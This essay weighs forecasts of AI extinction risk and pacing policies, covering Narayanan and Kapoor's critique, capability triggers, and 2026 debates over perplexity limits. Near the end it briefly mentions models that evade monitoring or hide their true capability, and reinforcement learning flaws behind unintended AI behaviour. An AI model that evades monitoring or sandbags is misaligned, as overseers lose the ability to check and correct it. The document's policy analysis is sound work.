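A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. No comparable theory exists for AI. Comparisons with the human brain, like those in Bio Anchors, rest on far less well-supported assumptions than the asteroid estimates and do not address loss of control.

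That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who knows it but never reports less than 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion for a better Brier score.

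So many forecasts are needed mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned such a rare event, about a thousand would be enough. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction, so the objection still holds for forecasts of extinction.

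Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Forecasters may give high probabilities to avoid the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, although nobody could apply that penalty after human extinction.

They accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them, but complain that many milestones mean little. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by scores on graduate exams. Their objection therefore doesn't affect most of the argument for wide timelines. It does apply to the charity's 30 points, because the value of an emergency plan depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is once AI arrives.

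### Acting without a number

A government that refuses to state a probability still has to choose. If it funds the programme instead of the plan, it acts as if it believed p was below 25%. Stating the number at least lets others see and dispute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that writing down an unstated guess does not make it reliable, and that a number may give it false authority. They think policymakers turn such numbers back into vague feelings anyway. For example, Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

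One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. The essay says such restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy would raise it.

Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to estimate what a measure would change. With asteroids, one can calculate the risk if nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as part of normal business. A single probability of doom does not show how much of that work the forecaster assumed, so policymakers cannot use it to estimate how much a new law would add.

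Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The first condition is sensible and doesn't require people to agree on a number. Narrow and Wide put p at 70% and 35%, both above 25%, so they can support the emergency plan together. The second condition is too strict. Fire insurance would fail it, because the buyer loses money if the house never burns.

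Ord puts the burden of proof on the people building AI. He told Wiblin that ordinary standards of evidence should apply to anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers, and that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of multiplication because, with billions of lives at stake, even a poorly supported 1% estimate would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Better forecasts would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because it is partly about whether the people building AI or the people restricting it have to justify themselves.

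### Acting on capabilities instead of dates

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. One way is to act when AI reaches a certain capability instead of in a certain year. If the charity will launch its emergency plan once AI makes AI research 1.5 times as fast, it doesn't need to decide beforehand whether that will happen in 2027 or 2040.

Such a rule can still work when progress surprises forecasters. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The charity's rule would have taken effect, while a plan based on August's dates would probably have left the money unspent. But the estimate was rough, so the rule might have taken effect too early.

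AI companies have begun to discuss which capability to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to give probabilities to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average logarithmic score of these forecasts with the sign reversed, and, if the loss is in bits:

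perplexity = 2^loss

A loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely continuations. A lower perplexity is better. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as people get better at making AI safe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify the level of the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

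Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. The most serious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the scores Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 for overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

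Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways its makers didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. A milestone two years away could then take up to about four years to reach.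 The delay would be useful, but people might still not have learned to monitor the AI by then.

In the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how easily a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that gives no probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could still be extremely capable. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and would advance very quickly once it was lifted. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because outsiders would probably notice blatant cheating and the companies could improve the standard later.

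Kaplan would track three more things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. These are closer to what people fear than perplexity is, but they are harder to measure, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide how good it is.

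Triggers still depend on forecasts, because a response has to take effect before the danger does. Suppose a government needs two years to set up an inspectorate, and the milestone is equally likely to follow the trigger after one year or after five. The inspectors will be too late half the time. A lower trigger that AI reached a year earlier would give them enough time in both cases, but would add a year of costs that might prove unnecessary. To choose the level, the government needs a probability distribution for the time between the trigger and the milestone. If a simple model by Tom Davidson is right, and better software alone can keep accelerating AI research, superintelligence is about a year away and a government that needs two years should already have started.
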